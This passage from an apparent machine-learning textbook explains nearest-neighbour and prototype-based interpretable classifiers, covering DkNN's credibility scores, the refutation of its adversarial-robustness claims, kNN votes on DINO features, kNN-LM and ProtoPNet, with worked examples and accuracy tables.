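Nearest-neighbour results depend heavily on how distance is measured. If we compare photographs pixel by pixel, moving a dog slightly to the left can change the distance more than replacing it with a cat. Pixel distances work fairly well on MNIST because its digits are centred and similar in size. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner reached 94.57% accuracy on MNIST with a vote among 75 neighbours in pixel space. The same vote reached 98.70% when they measured distance between representations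 from the third layer of a small network, compared with 98.78% for the network on its own.

DkNN takes such a vote at several layers at once. It works in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network in the ordinary way.
2. Pass every training example through the network, and store its representation at each layer along with its label.
3. Pass the new input through the network. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the input, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
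4. For each candidate label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
5. Compare this count with the counts for a set of held-out examples, called the calibration set.

For MNIST, Papernot and McDaniel used three convolutional layers and the layer of ten logits, but not the softmax. Each prediction therefore rests on 300 votes across the four layers, although the same training image can be counted at more than one layer.

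The count in the fourth step is the nonconformity of the input $x$ with the label $j$. If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, then

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \}\right|$$

A low count means the training data support the label, but whether a count is low depends on the task. Forty dissenting votes out of 300 might be unusual for clean digits and normal for blurred house numbers, so DkNN needs the fifth step.

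### From votes to credibility

The last step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that judges a proposed label by how strange it would look among examples whose labels are known. For each calibration example, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree with its correct label. These counts form a set $A$. The p-value of label $j$ for a new input is the share of calibration counts that are at least as large as the count for $j$:

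$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

DkNN then predicts the label with the largest p-value. It reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value as its confidence.

Suppose a network has two layers and we look for five neighbours at each. For a handwritten digit, the neighbours at the first layer are labelled 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, and those at the second are labelled 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9. Ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.

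| Candidate label | Disagree at layer 1 | Disagree at layer 2 | Total | Calibration counts at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Any other digit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The prediction is 4, with a credibility of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.9. The credibility is 0.3 because three of the ten calibration images had no more support for their correct label than this image has for "4".

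Now suppose someone gives the same network a picture of a letter. The picture's nearest neighbours are labelled 4, 9, 7, 1 and 6 at the first layer and 4, 4, 9, 7 and 6 at the second. Seven of the ten have a label other than 4, so 4 gets a p-value of 0.1. For every other digit, at least eight have a different label, so the p-value is 0. DkNN again predicts 4, but its credibility is only 0.1, while its confidence has risen to 1 because all the other digits have p-values of 0. Confidence therefore compares the prediction with the other digits, while credibility measures whether the training data support it. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence for most inputs and concentrated on credibility.

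A smaller count never gives a smaller p-value, so unless two labels tie, the predicted label is the most common one among all the neighbours. The calibration set affects only how much support DkNN reports for that label.

### Accuracy against the underlying network

DkNN has an unusually well-matched baseline, which is the same network with the same weights and its usual final step. Papernot and McDaniel tested it on MNIST, on house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and on 43 types of traffic sign (GTSRB). They held out 750 test images each from MNIST and SVHN for calibration, and 850 from GTSRB.

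| Dataset | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Other researchers found similarly small differences in accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt DkNN for MNIST in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. It scored 98.83%, and the network alone scored 99.24%. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied DkNN to two kinds of text classifier on five tasks, including classifying film reviews and types of question. Its accuracy was never more than 0.4 percentage points below the network's. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, DkNN scored 81.0% and the network 81.2%.

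The vote therefore reduces accuracy very little on these tasks. The network has already learned to separate the classes, so by the last layers most training examples near a new input share its label, and almost any simple classifier would do well there. The image networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and none of these tests used a dataset as varied as ImageNet. Sitawarin and Wagner did try a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a vote at a single layer, and it scored 93.01%, compared with 92.99% without the vote.

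### Low credibility as a warning

Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, not the probability that the prediction is correct. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, the correct label will get a p-value of 0.1 or lower at most about 10% of the time. In the version rebuilt by Sitawarin and Wagner, ordinary MNIST test images had an average credibility of 0.66, although nearly 99% of the predictions were right.

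Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless compared credibility with accuracy, because they thought a good score should rise in line with the share of correct predictions. On ordinary test images, the softmax probability did this better than credibility. They argued that the softmax gives almost every image a probability above 0.8, so it hardly separates easy images from difficult ones, whereas credibility scores are spread over more of the range.

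Credibility did better on inputs that the networks had never learned to classify. Papernot and McDaniel tested the MNIST network on NotMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J in various fonts, and the house-number network on photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. The table shows the average scores.

| Network | Unfamiliar input | Softmax probability | DkNN credibility |
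|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

When a digit classifier is given an image of a letter, its softmax still has to divide 100% among the digits, whereas DkNN can give every digit a low p-value to indicate that none of them fits.

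The comparison still makes DkNN look somewhat better than it is, because credibility is also lower than the softmax probability on familiar images. An average credibility of 6% on letters is useful only if few genuine digits score that low, and by construction up to about 6% of them will. Averages also don't show how many of the letters scored high. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee a low p-value for an unfamiliar input, since its guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration set. If the network places a letter among the fours at every layer, DkNN will classify it as a 4 with high credibility.

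High credibility can also help find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where DkNN's label had high credibility but differed from the official one. Several of the official labels were plainly wrong, including an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Others were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer seems to have corrected from a 5 to a 0, and two house-number images labelled with a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. The search found no labelling errors among the traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel show only a selection of the images and don't report how many the search returned, so we can't tell how much checking it would save someone cleaning a dataset.

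### What the neighbours explain

The neighbours' labels completely determine the vote. If a reader finds that 20 of the 300 neighbours are mislabelled, they can correct the labels and recount the votes by hand. DkNN therefore passes the test of having its interpretable parts on the path to the output. Correcting the labels would not remove every effect of the errors, though, because the network learned its representations from the old labels.

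The separate lists for each layer also show where in the network the neighbours begin to disagree. The nonconformity score loses this information because it adds up the dissenting votes from all layers. An input with 75 dissenting votes at the first layer and none elsewhere gets the same score as one with 75 spread over four layers.

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes DkNN as a tool for post-hoc explanation. That description fits only when the prediction comes from the softmax and the neighbours merely illustrate it.

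#### The photograph classified as basketball

In the best-known example in the DkNN paper, the neighbours only illustrate the softmax's answer. Stock and Cissé had found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and had linked the error to a bias about skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel downloaded a pretrained ResNet and looked up the ten training images of basketball whose representations in the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's.

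Seven of the ten images showed black players and three showed white players. Many showed a ball of similar colour to the football in the air near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the ball had contributed to the error along with skin colour. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest images from that class all showed white tennis players, usually on grass, dressed in white and with one hand raised.

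The example doesn't test DkNN as they defined it, because it used one layer instead of all of them and took the class from the ResNet's own output. They took neighbours only from the predicted class, so the images were bound to show basketball, whatever had caused the prediction.

The neighbours also cannot distinguish between the possible causes. Black players might make up seven out of ten people in the whole basketball class, in which case the ten neighbours would be no evidence that skin colour affected the prediction. Cropping out the ball changed the prediction, which is better evidence that the ball mattered. But the crop also changed the framing, and a person could have tried it without seeing any neighbours. All of this evidence comes from a single photograph.

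Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran a more informative test, in which they knew in advance what the network relied on. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures. The network was 96.5% accurate when the patches matched the animals and 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it had learned little besides the patches. They report that DkNN's neighbours revealed this shortcut, as did saliency maps and their own method. But a large coloured patch is easy to notice in a row of pictures, and someone who isn't looking for a subtler cue might miss it.

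#### Finding the words that matter

Neighbours don't show which part of the input mattered. The usual gradient methods can't show this either, because small changes to the input leave the vote exactly the same until one neighbour replaces another. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) describes this problem for nearest-neighbour classifiers in general and avoids it by rewriting the vote as an equivalent neural network.

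Wallace and colleagues used a simpler method for text, deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. They compared this with two standard methods, one based on the fall in softmax probability and the other on gradients. In film reviews of about 20 words, the neighbour method highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the other two.

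They also tested the word "terribly", which is negative by itself but not in a phrase such as "terribly charismatic". They added it to 66 positive reviews and ranked the words in each review from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with the neighbour method, 1.7 with softmax probabilities and 1.1 with gradients, so the two standard methods usually ranked it as the most negative word or close to it.

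Shorter and more sensible highlights are more plausible, but may not be more faithful. The neighbour method leaves many words unhighlighted because removing any one of them often doesn't change the vote. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes highlights nothing, for example when a review expresses the same praise in four ways. Each word then looks irrelevant by itself, although together they decide the label. This can happen in any erasure test.

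On the task about pairs of sentences, the method revealed that the model had learned a shortcut. The crowdworkers who wrote the dataset had often used certain words when inventing a contradiction, and the model relied on those words. "Nobody", for example, ranked as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction.

### The robustness claims and their refutation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice or care about, so that a network misclassifies it. Papernot and McDaniel argued that DkNN should resist such attacks. The effect of a small change to the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, so at the early layers the altered image should still lie near training images of the correct class. To fool DkNN, an attacker would have to make the image resemble the wrong class at every layer, which should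 be hard without changing what the image shows.

Their first results fitted this argument. They altered images with three standard attacks aimed at the underlying network. On MNIST, the attacks cut the network's accuracy to 27.1%, 0.7% and 0.7%, while DkNN classified 54.9%, 16.8% and 94.4% of the same images correctly. Its accuracy varied just as widely on the other two datasets, but most of its errors had low credibility. At the early layers, altered images also had neighbours with more varied labels than normal images did.

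These attacks took no account of the vote, so Papernot and McDaniel tried one that did. It altered an image so that its first-layer representation resembled that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of images of house numbers. They argued that these successes hardly counted, because the altered images had become ambiguous or really did show the new digit.

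Sitawarin and Wagner showed that this test had been too weak. They designed an attack that targeted the vote directly, across all the layers. When no pixel could change by more than a fifth of the range from black to white, their attack cut DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 17.44%, whereas the earlier kind of attack had left it at 88.91%. With a limit of three tenths, accuracy fell to zero. Changes of this size show as a grey haze, but most of the digits remained easy to read.

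The original argument failed because DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so an attacker can lose at some layers and still win overall. In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most neighbours of an altered 6 were still sixes at the first layer, but most were fives at the later layers, so five won the vote.

Credibility, the second defence, did not reliably flag the altered images. Most of them scored below 0.1, but if DkNN rejected every input below that level, 28% of the altered images would still pass, or 43% with the larger changes. Accuracy on normal images would fall from 98.83% to 91.15%. A loss of about this size follows from the method, since a cut-off of 0.1 by definition rejects up to a tenth of ordinary inputs. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was could probably do better. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning sign than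 the softmax probability.

The vote can fail even when an attack targets only the network. In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) used a simplified DkNN with two of the deeper layers of a VGG16. On normal CIFAR-10 images it was 91.78% accurate, compared with 92.24% for the network. On images altered to fool the network, both scored 0.06%. They found that votes from deeper layers were more accurate on normal images but less robust. The early layers, which the original argument relied on, classified worst. Training the network on altered images and adding such images to the stored examples raised accuracy under attack to 50.48%, but lowered accuracy on normal images to 78.44%.

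Sitawarin and Wagner also tested whether a neighbour vote at one layer makes networks harder to fool. It seemed to help on MNIST, but with an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller changes were enough to fool the system than without the vote. Robustness thus depends mainly on the representations, and the vote adds little when they are fragile.

### Storage and search

DkNN has to keep a representation of every training example at every layer it uses, whereas an ordinary network doesn't need its training data after training. For the MNIST network, Papernot and McDaniel list layer sizes of 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10, so each 784-pixel image requires 15,882 stored numbers. With 60,000 training images and four bytes per number, that is about 3.8 gigabytes, roughly 80 times the size of the images.

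The storage required grows quickly with larger images and datasets. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces 112 × 112 × 64 numbers per image, so storing that layer alone for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 4 terabytes. Storing the 2,048 averaged numbers at the end of the network would take only about 10 gigabytes. Classifiers that look for neighbours in pretrained features usually store one such vector per image, which makes them practical, but they no longer check every layer.

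Comparing each new input with all the stored vectors would also be slow. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. The search then examines only the matching buckets. It may miss some of the true nearest neighbours, but the explanation remains exact because the examples it finds are the ones that vote. Wallace and colleagues used a slower, more accurate search because they wanted better explanations.

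Kroeger and Bindschaedler's method needs far less storage than DkNN because it groups the representations at each layer into a few clusters and keeps only the cluster centres. It describes each input by the sequence of clusters the input passes through. On a task with five hair colours, a separate model given only this sequence matched the network's answer 90% of the time. The sequence is an approximate, post-hoc summary, though, and individual training examples no longer determine the prediction.

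*GraphNNK* (2026) still uses training examples to make the decision, but relies on a single representation. It classifies graphs, such as molecules, and replaces the softmax layer with a weighted average over a few informative training examples. On one set of chemical compounds it was more accurate than the softmax, but only when the network had already learned good representations.

### Closeness that people cannot see

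Showing someone a similar case is a natural way to explain a decision. A doctor might justify a diagnosis by pointing to an earlier patient with the same rash. But *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. Even when the resemblance is clear, its degree is hard to interpret from a number such as a cosine of 0.93 between two vectors.

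In DkNN, the network determines which images count as similar, and people can't directly see how. Suppose a photograph of a husky in snow has 75 neighbours that also show huskies in snow. The network may have matched the dogs, the snow or the way the camera rendered the light. A person looking at the pictures will probably assume it matched the dogs, and may be wrong even though the neighbours are the real basis of the vote. A BagNet would at least show whether the evidence came from patches of fur or patches of snow.

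The attacks on DkNN show how far similarity within the network can diverge from similarity as people see it. An altered 6 still looks like a 6 to a person, but most of its neighbours at the later layers are fives. Someone who saw only those neighbours would correctly conclude that the network treats the image as a 5, but would see no reason for it in the images.

The choice of similarity measure also affects which examples appear. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) compared several measures for finding training examples that explain a network's prediction, using minimal requirements such as that the most similar example should belong to the same class as the input. Some measures did badly even on these requirements, and the paper recommends against using them. The best was the cosine between gradients, which compares how two examples would change the network's weights. DkNN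 leaves less choice of measure, because the examples that explain its prediction are the same ones whose labels were counted in the vote. A different measure might find more convincing pictures, but they would not be the ones that decided the label.

Neighbours are informative even when the reason for their closeness is unknown. A user can check whether their labels are right, whether they come from one hospital or many, and whether the training data contain anything like the new case. To find out what made them neighbours, the user has to change the input, for example by replacing the snow with grass, and see whether the list changes. Prototype networks are meant to make the comparison more specific by matching parts of an image with learned reference parts.

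## Nearest-neighbour classification on pretrained features

A nearest-neighbour vote at the last layer alone is practical on ImageNet, unlike DkNN's vote at every layer. It works well only if the network gives images of the same class similar representations. Since 2021, networks trained without labels have done this well enough for a simple vote to classify about 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

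### Learning similarity without labels

These networks learn by self-supervised training, in which the training task is made from the images themselves. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. DINO takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph and varies their colours. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them and learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO also adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep the two copies from agreeing trivially by giving every image the same output.

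A student network given only a husky's ear therefore has to match the output of a teacher network given most of the dog. No labels indicate that two photographs both show huskies. Their features probably end up close together because whatever different crops of one husky have in common, other huskies often have too. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) found that removing the small crops lowered the accuracy of a neighbour vote on ImageNet from 79.1% to 72.4%. A network trained only to predict the features of hidden patches, without matching whole crops, scored 1.8%.

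### How the vote works

Caron and colleagues describe the procedure that later work on these networks usually follows:

1. Freeze the pretrained network, pass the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through it, and store each image's representation and label.
2. Compute the representation of the new image and its cosine similarity to every stored one.
3. Keep the *k* most similar training images. Caron and colleagues found that 20 worked best.
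4. Give each of these neighbours a weight that grows with its similarity, add up the weights for each label, and predict the label with the largest total.

If $s_i$ is the similarity of neighbour $i$ and $y_i$ its label, the total for class $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} e^{s_i / 0.07}$$

Each neighbour's share of the vote is its weight divided by the sum of all *k* weights, as in any softmax. The number 0.07 is called the temperature. A neighbour whose similarity is 0.07 higher than another's counts about 2.7 times as much, and a lower temperature would favour the closest neighbours more strongly. Caron and colleagues took the value from earlier work without tuning it. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) tried other temperatures and found they did worse.

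The smallest DINO transformer represents each image with 384 numbers, so the whole store takes up about 2 gigabytes. A graphics card can compare a new image with every stored image in a single matrix multiplication.

Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022) give a real example with five neighbours in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*. They used CLIP features and counted every neighbour equally. The table adds the shares that the formula above would give the same five images.

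| Training image | Label | Similarity | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| n02129604_3309 | tiger | 0.938 | 23.3% |
| n02123159_3499 | tiger cat | 0.932 | 21.4% |
| n02123159_3891 | tiger cat | 0.924 | 19.1% |
| n02129604_3107 | tiger | 0.920 | 18.1% |
| n02123159_7344 | tiger cat | 0.920 | 18.1% |

The new photograph shows a tiger, but "tiger cat" wins with 58.6% of the weighted vote, and would also win a simple count by three to two. Nakata and colleagues looked at the neighbours and found that all three "tiger cat" images were mislabelled.

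The five shares are similar because the similarities lie within 0.02 of one another. The closest picture alone is therefore a poor summary of the vote, and a reader has to look at the whole list. Classifying by the single nearest image gives a shorter explanation but lowers accuracy. With features from DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, Geirhos and colleagues reached 81.1% on ImageNet this way and 83.6% with the softmax vote. Using too many neighbours also lowered accuracy, because the softmax gives distant ones too much weight. Weights based only on a neighbour's rank, 1/(2 + rank), avoided this decline.

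### Accuracy against a linear classifier

The natural baseline is a linear classifier trained on the same frozen features, since only the last step differs. It learns from the labels how much weight to give each number in the representation for each class, so it can give little weight to numbers that mostly encode the background. Cosine similarity can't do this because it has no learned weights.

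*DINOv2* (2023) trained its model on 142 million selected images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion weights and over a billion images. Sunagad and colleagues (2026) and Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (*Growing to See*, 2026) used the same methods to train smaller networks on ImageNet alone. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-g is a larger vision transformer than ViT-L, and the number after the slash in a model's name is the side length of a patch in pixels.

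| Features | Neighbour vote | Linear classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (2021), ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 75.3% | 7.8 |
| DINO (2021), ViT-S/8 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 1.4 |
| iBOT (2021), ViT-L/16 | 72.9% | 82.3% | 9.4 |
| DINOv2 (2023), ViT-B/14 | 82.1% | 84.5% | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 (2023), ViT-g/14 | 83.5% | 86.5% | 3.0 |
| DINOv3 (2025), shortened training | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 |
| DINOv2 method on ImageNet (2026), ViT-L/16 | 80.4% | 80.6% | 0.2 |
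| DINOv3 method on ImageNet (2026), ViT-L/16 | 82.2% | 83.4% | 1.2 |

For earlier self-supervised versions of ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour vote was 7 to 12 points less accurate than a linear classifier. DINO on a small transformer cut the gap to 1.4 points. In the largest models, the gap has stayed between two and three points while both accuracies rose. It is smaller in the 2026 networks, but their linear classifiers are also less accurate than those of the largest models.

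Part of the improvement was deliberate, because *DINOv2*'s developers chose changes to training by their effect on the neighbour vote. They started from an earlier method, iBOT, and in their experiments the vote gained 9.1 points while the linear classifier gained 2.2. One of the changes, a penalty that spreads the representations out more evenly, added 2.3 points to the vote and 0.6 to the linear classifier.

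Other kinds of pretraining work poorly with the nearest-neighbour vote. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. With features from a ViT-L/16 trained this way, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 31.4% for the vote and 60.3% for a linear classifier. The features evidently contain much of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but images of the same class don't lie close together.

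The size of the gap also depends on how well researchers train the linear classifier. Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, tested the published DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and got 81.9% with the vote and 80.1% to 80.4% with a linear classifier. *DINOv2* reports 84.5% for a linear classifier on the same model. When the vote appears to beat a linear classifier, the classifier may therefore just be poorly tuned, and gaps of a point or two are hard to compare across papers.

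Training the whole network with labels gives higher accuracy still. *DINOv2* reports that its largest model reached 88.9% after all its weights were fine-tuned on ImageNet, and that the best classifier of any kind at the time reached 91.1%, 7.6 points above the neighbour vote's 83.5%. A closer comparison uses two small transformers of the same size, trained on the same ImageNet images. ViT-S trained with labels scores 79.8%, while the neighbour vote on features from DINO, which trains without labels, scores 74.5%.

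Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs may also overstate how well the vote works on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for standard classifiers, Geirhos and colleagues got 58.8% with a vote on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 features, compared with 71.3% for the linear classifier. On sketches, however, the vote was slightly more accurate, at 61.5% against 59.3%.

The papers on DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the three studies from 2026, use the nearest-neighbour vote to measure how good the features are. Caron and colleagues chose it because results from linear classifiers and further training varied widely with the learning rate. The vote needs almost no tuning and only one pass through the training images. These papers therefore document the vote's accuracy well, but they provide no evidence about how well neighbours explain a prediction.

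### Adding examples

Nakata et al. and Geirhos et al. instead propose using the vote to make decisions. Every part of a class's score comes from a specific training image, which a user can look up if the system keeps the originals. As with DkNN, the images do not show why the network represents them as similar to the input.

The system can also learn new classes without retraining. When an ordinary network trains further on new data alone, it tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Adding vectors to a store leaves the network's weights and the existing vectors unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues added images of 64 classes not in ImageNet to a store of ImageNet features. The vote classified about 87% of test images from the new classes correctly, while accuracy on the original 1,000 classes fell by no more than 0.04 points.

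A better network needs fewer stored examples. With one stored image per class, the vote on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 features was right for about 59% of ImageNet photographs. With roughly 70,000 stored images, it was as accurate as the much smaller ViT-S/14 with all 1.28 million. Accuracy continued to rise when Geirhos and colleagues expanded the store towards a billion images, but another network had labelled the additional images and nobody had checked those labels by hand. A vote can therefore be traced to a particular image whose label is a network's guess.

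They also gave the 50 nearest images and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that processes images and text, and asked it to choose the label. Accuracy rose from 83.5% with the vote alone to 88.5%. Without the neighbours, Gemini scored 69.6%. But using Gemini gives up the main advantage of the vote, because nobody can tell how much each neighbour contributed to Gemini's answer.

### What correcting an example changes

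In the tiger example, correcting all three wrong labels to "tiger" would make the vote unanimous. Correcting any one of them would be enough to change the prediction, since correcting even the least similar would give "tiger" 59.5% of the vote. The effect of deleting the three images is less predictable, because the next three most similar images would replace them in the vote.

Correcting or deleting a stored image can change the vote only for inputs that have it among their *k* nearest neighbours, so the effects are easy to check. By contrast, training a standard network on a corrected label may change any of its weights, and therefore its predictions for unrelated images.

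However, the edit does not change the representation. If the network's features do not separate tigers from striped cats, the classifier will still confuse them even when every label is right. Fixing that requires a different network or more training.

Correcting a wrong label removes all of its influence if the network was trained without labels, as DINO was, because the label affects only the neighbours' vote. DkNN uses a network trained on the labels, so a wrong label also affects the features, and correcting it afterwards changes only the vote.

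Removing an image's influence altogether is harder, because self-supervised training uses the image even though it ignores the label. DINO learned from the same ImageNet photographs that later served as neighbours for classification. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues drew 10% of the training batches from ImageNet alone. Geirhos and colleagues describe deleting an image from the store as "perfect unlearning". Deletion does remove the image from the vote, but it removes the image's influence from the whole system only if the network never trained on it.

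An experiment in *DINOv2* gives an idea of how much the features depend on these images. It compares a model pretrained on a 22,000-class version of ImageNet with one pretrained on the same collection without the 1,000 classes used for testing. Linear accuracy on those classes was 85.9% when pretraining included them and 85.3% when it did not. On ImageNet-A the difference was larger, at 73.5% against 70.3%. Since leaving out 1,000 classes has such a small effect, leaving out one photograph should hardly affect accuracy. But someone who deletes an image for privacy or copyright reasons may want no trace of it to remain, and deleting its stored vector does not ensure that.

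### Nearest neighbours in language models

Language models predict the next word of a text, so every position in the training text can serve as a stored example. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization through Memorization*, stored a representation of each context together with the word that followed it. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, this came to about 100 million pairs. To predict a word, the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and lets their next words vote, weighted by a softmax over distance. It then mixes the result with the ordinary model's probabilities:

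$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

With λ = 0.25, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. But the neighbours explain only part of each prediction. If the vote gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.4, the mixture gives 0.5, of which 0.2 (0.25 × 0.8) comes from stored examples.

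Later work found that the benefit was narrower than the average suggests. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), Wang, Song and colleagues showed that the neighbours made most words harder to predict but made a minority so much easier that the average improved. The system's text was no better than the ordinary model's by either automatic measures or human judgement. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), Geng, Zhao and Rush found that neighbours helped with tasks that depend on recalling or matching patterns but not with reasoning that combines several facts, even when the search retrieved the right information.

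## Prototype networks: comparing image parts with learned examples

A prototype network compares parts of an image with a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, which it learns during training. This set is smaller than the one needed for a nearest-neighbour vote, which compares whole images and has to store every training example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet's explanations have the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a bird in the training set".

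### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of a standard network such as ResNet-34, known as its backbone, and replaces the final layer. A prediction takes four steps:

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position.
2. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance from the prototype to each of the 49 grid vectors and converts each distance into a similarity score.
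3. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which is the prototype's best match anywhere in the image.
4. A linear layer multiplies the prototypes' scores by weights and adds them up to give the logit of each species.

If *d* is the squared distance between a prototype and a grid vector, the similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, one of 0.1 gives 2.4, one of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2.

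One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head scores 6.5 against one prototype of that species, and its wing scores 4.4 against another. Suppose the network had only these two prototypes and a third, invented here, for the head of a downy woodpecker.

| Prototype | Similarity | Contribution to red-bellied | Contribution to downy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a red-bellied woodpecker | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
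| Wing of a red-bellied woodpecker | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Head of a downy woodpecker | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Logit | | 10.9 | 2.1 |

The network classifies the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker, and the wing alone would have been enough for that result. The table uses weights of 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the other. The real network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. It starts training with a weight of −0.5 between a prototype and every other species, and a later stage pushes these negative weights towards zero so that a species' score comes mainly from the bird's resemblance to that species' prototypes rather than its lack of resemblance to others.

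### Replacing prototypes with real patches

Chen and colleagues first train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. One extra term in the loss pulls some part of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and a second pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other classes.

After this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show a user. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with the nearest grid vector from any training image of the same class. If a prototype is (0.30, 0.70) and the nearest such vector is (0.32, 0.69), the prototype becomes (0.32, 0.69). The user sees a crop of the photograph that supplied this vector. Chen and colleagues then retrain only the linear layer to recover some accuracy.

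They prove that the replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least about 14, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

A ProtoPNet explanation shows the exact similarity scores and weights, and which training photograph supplied each prototype. As with DkNN, it doesn't show why the network places two vectors close together. The prototypes may also repeat the same evidence. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that the original ProtoPNet often compares mostly the same part of the object.

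### Accuracy with and without prototypes

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNets and standard networks on the same photographs, cropped to the bird using bounding boxes supplied with the dataset. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Backbone | Standard network | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
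| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

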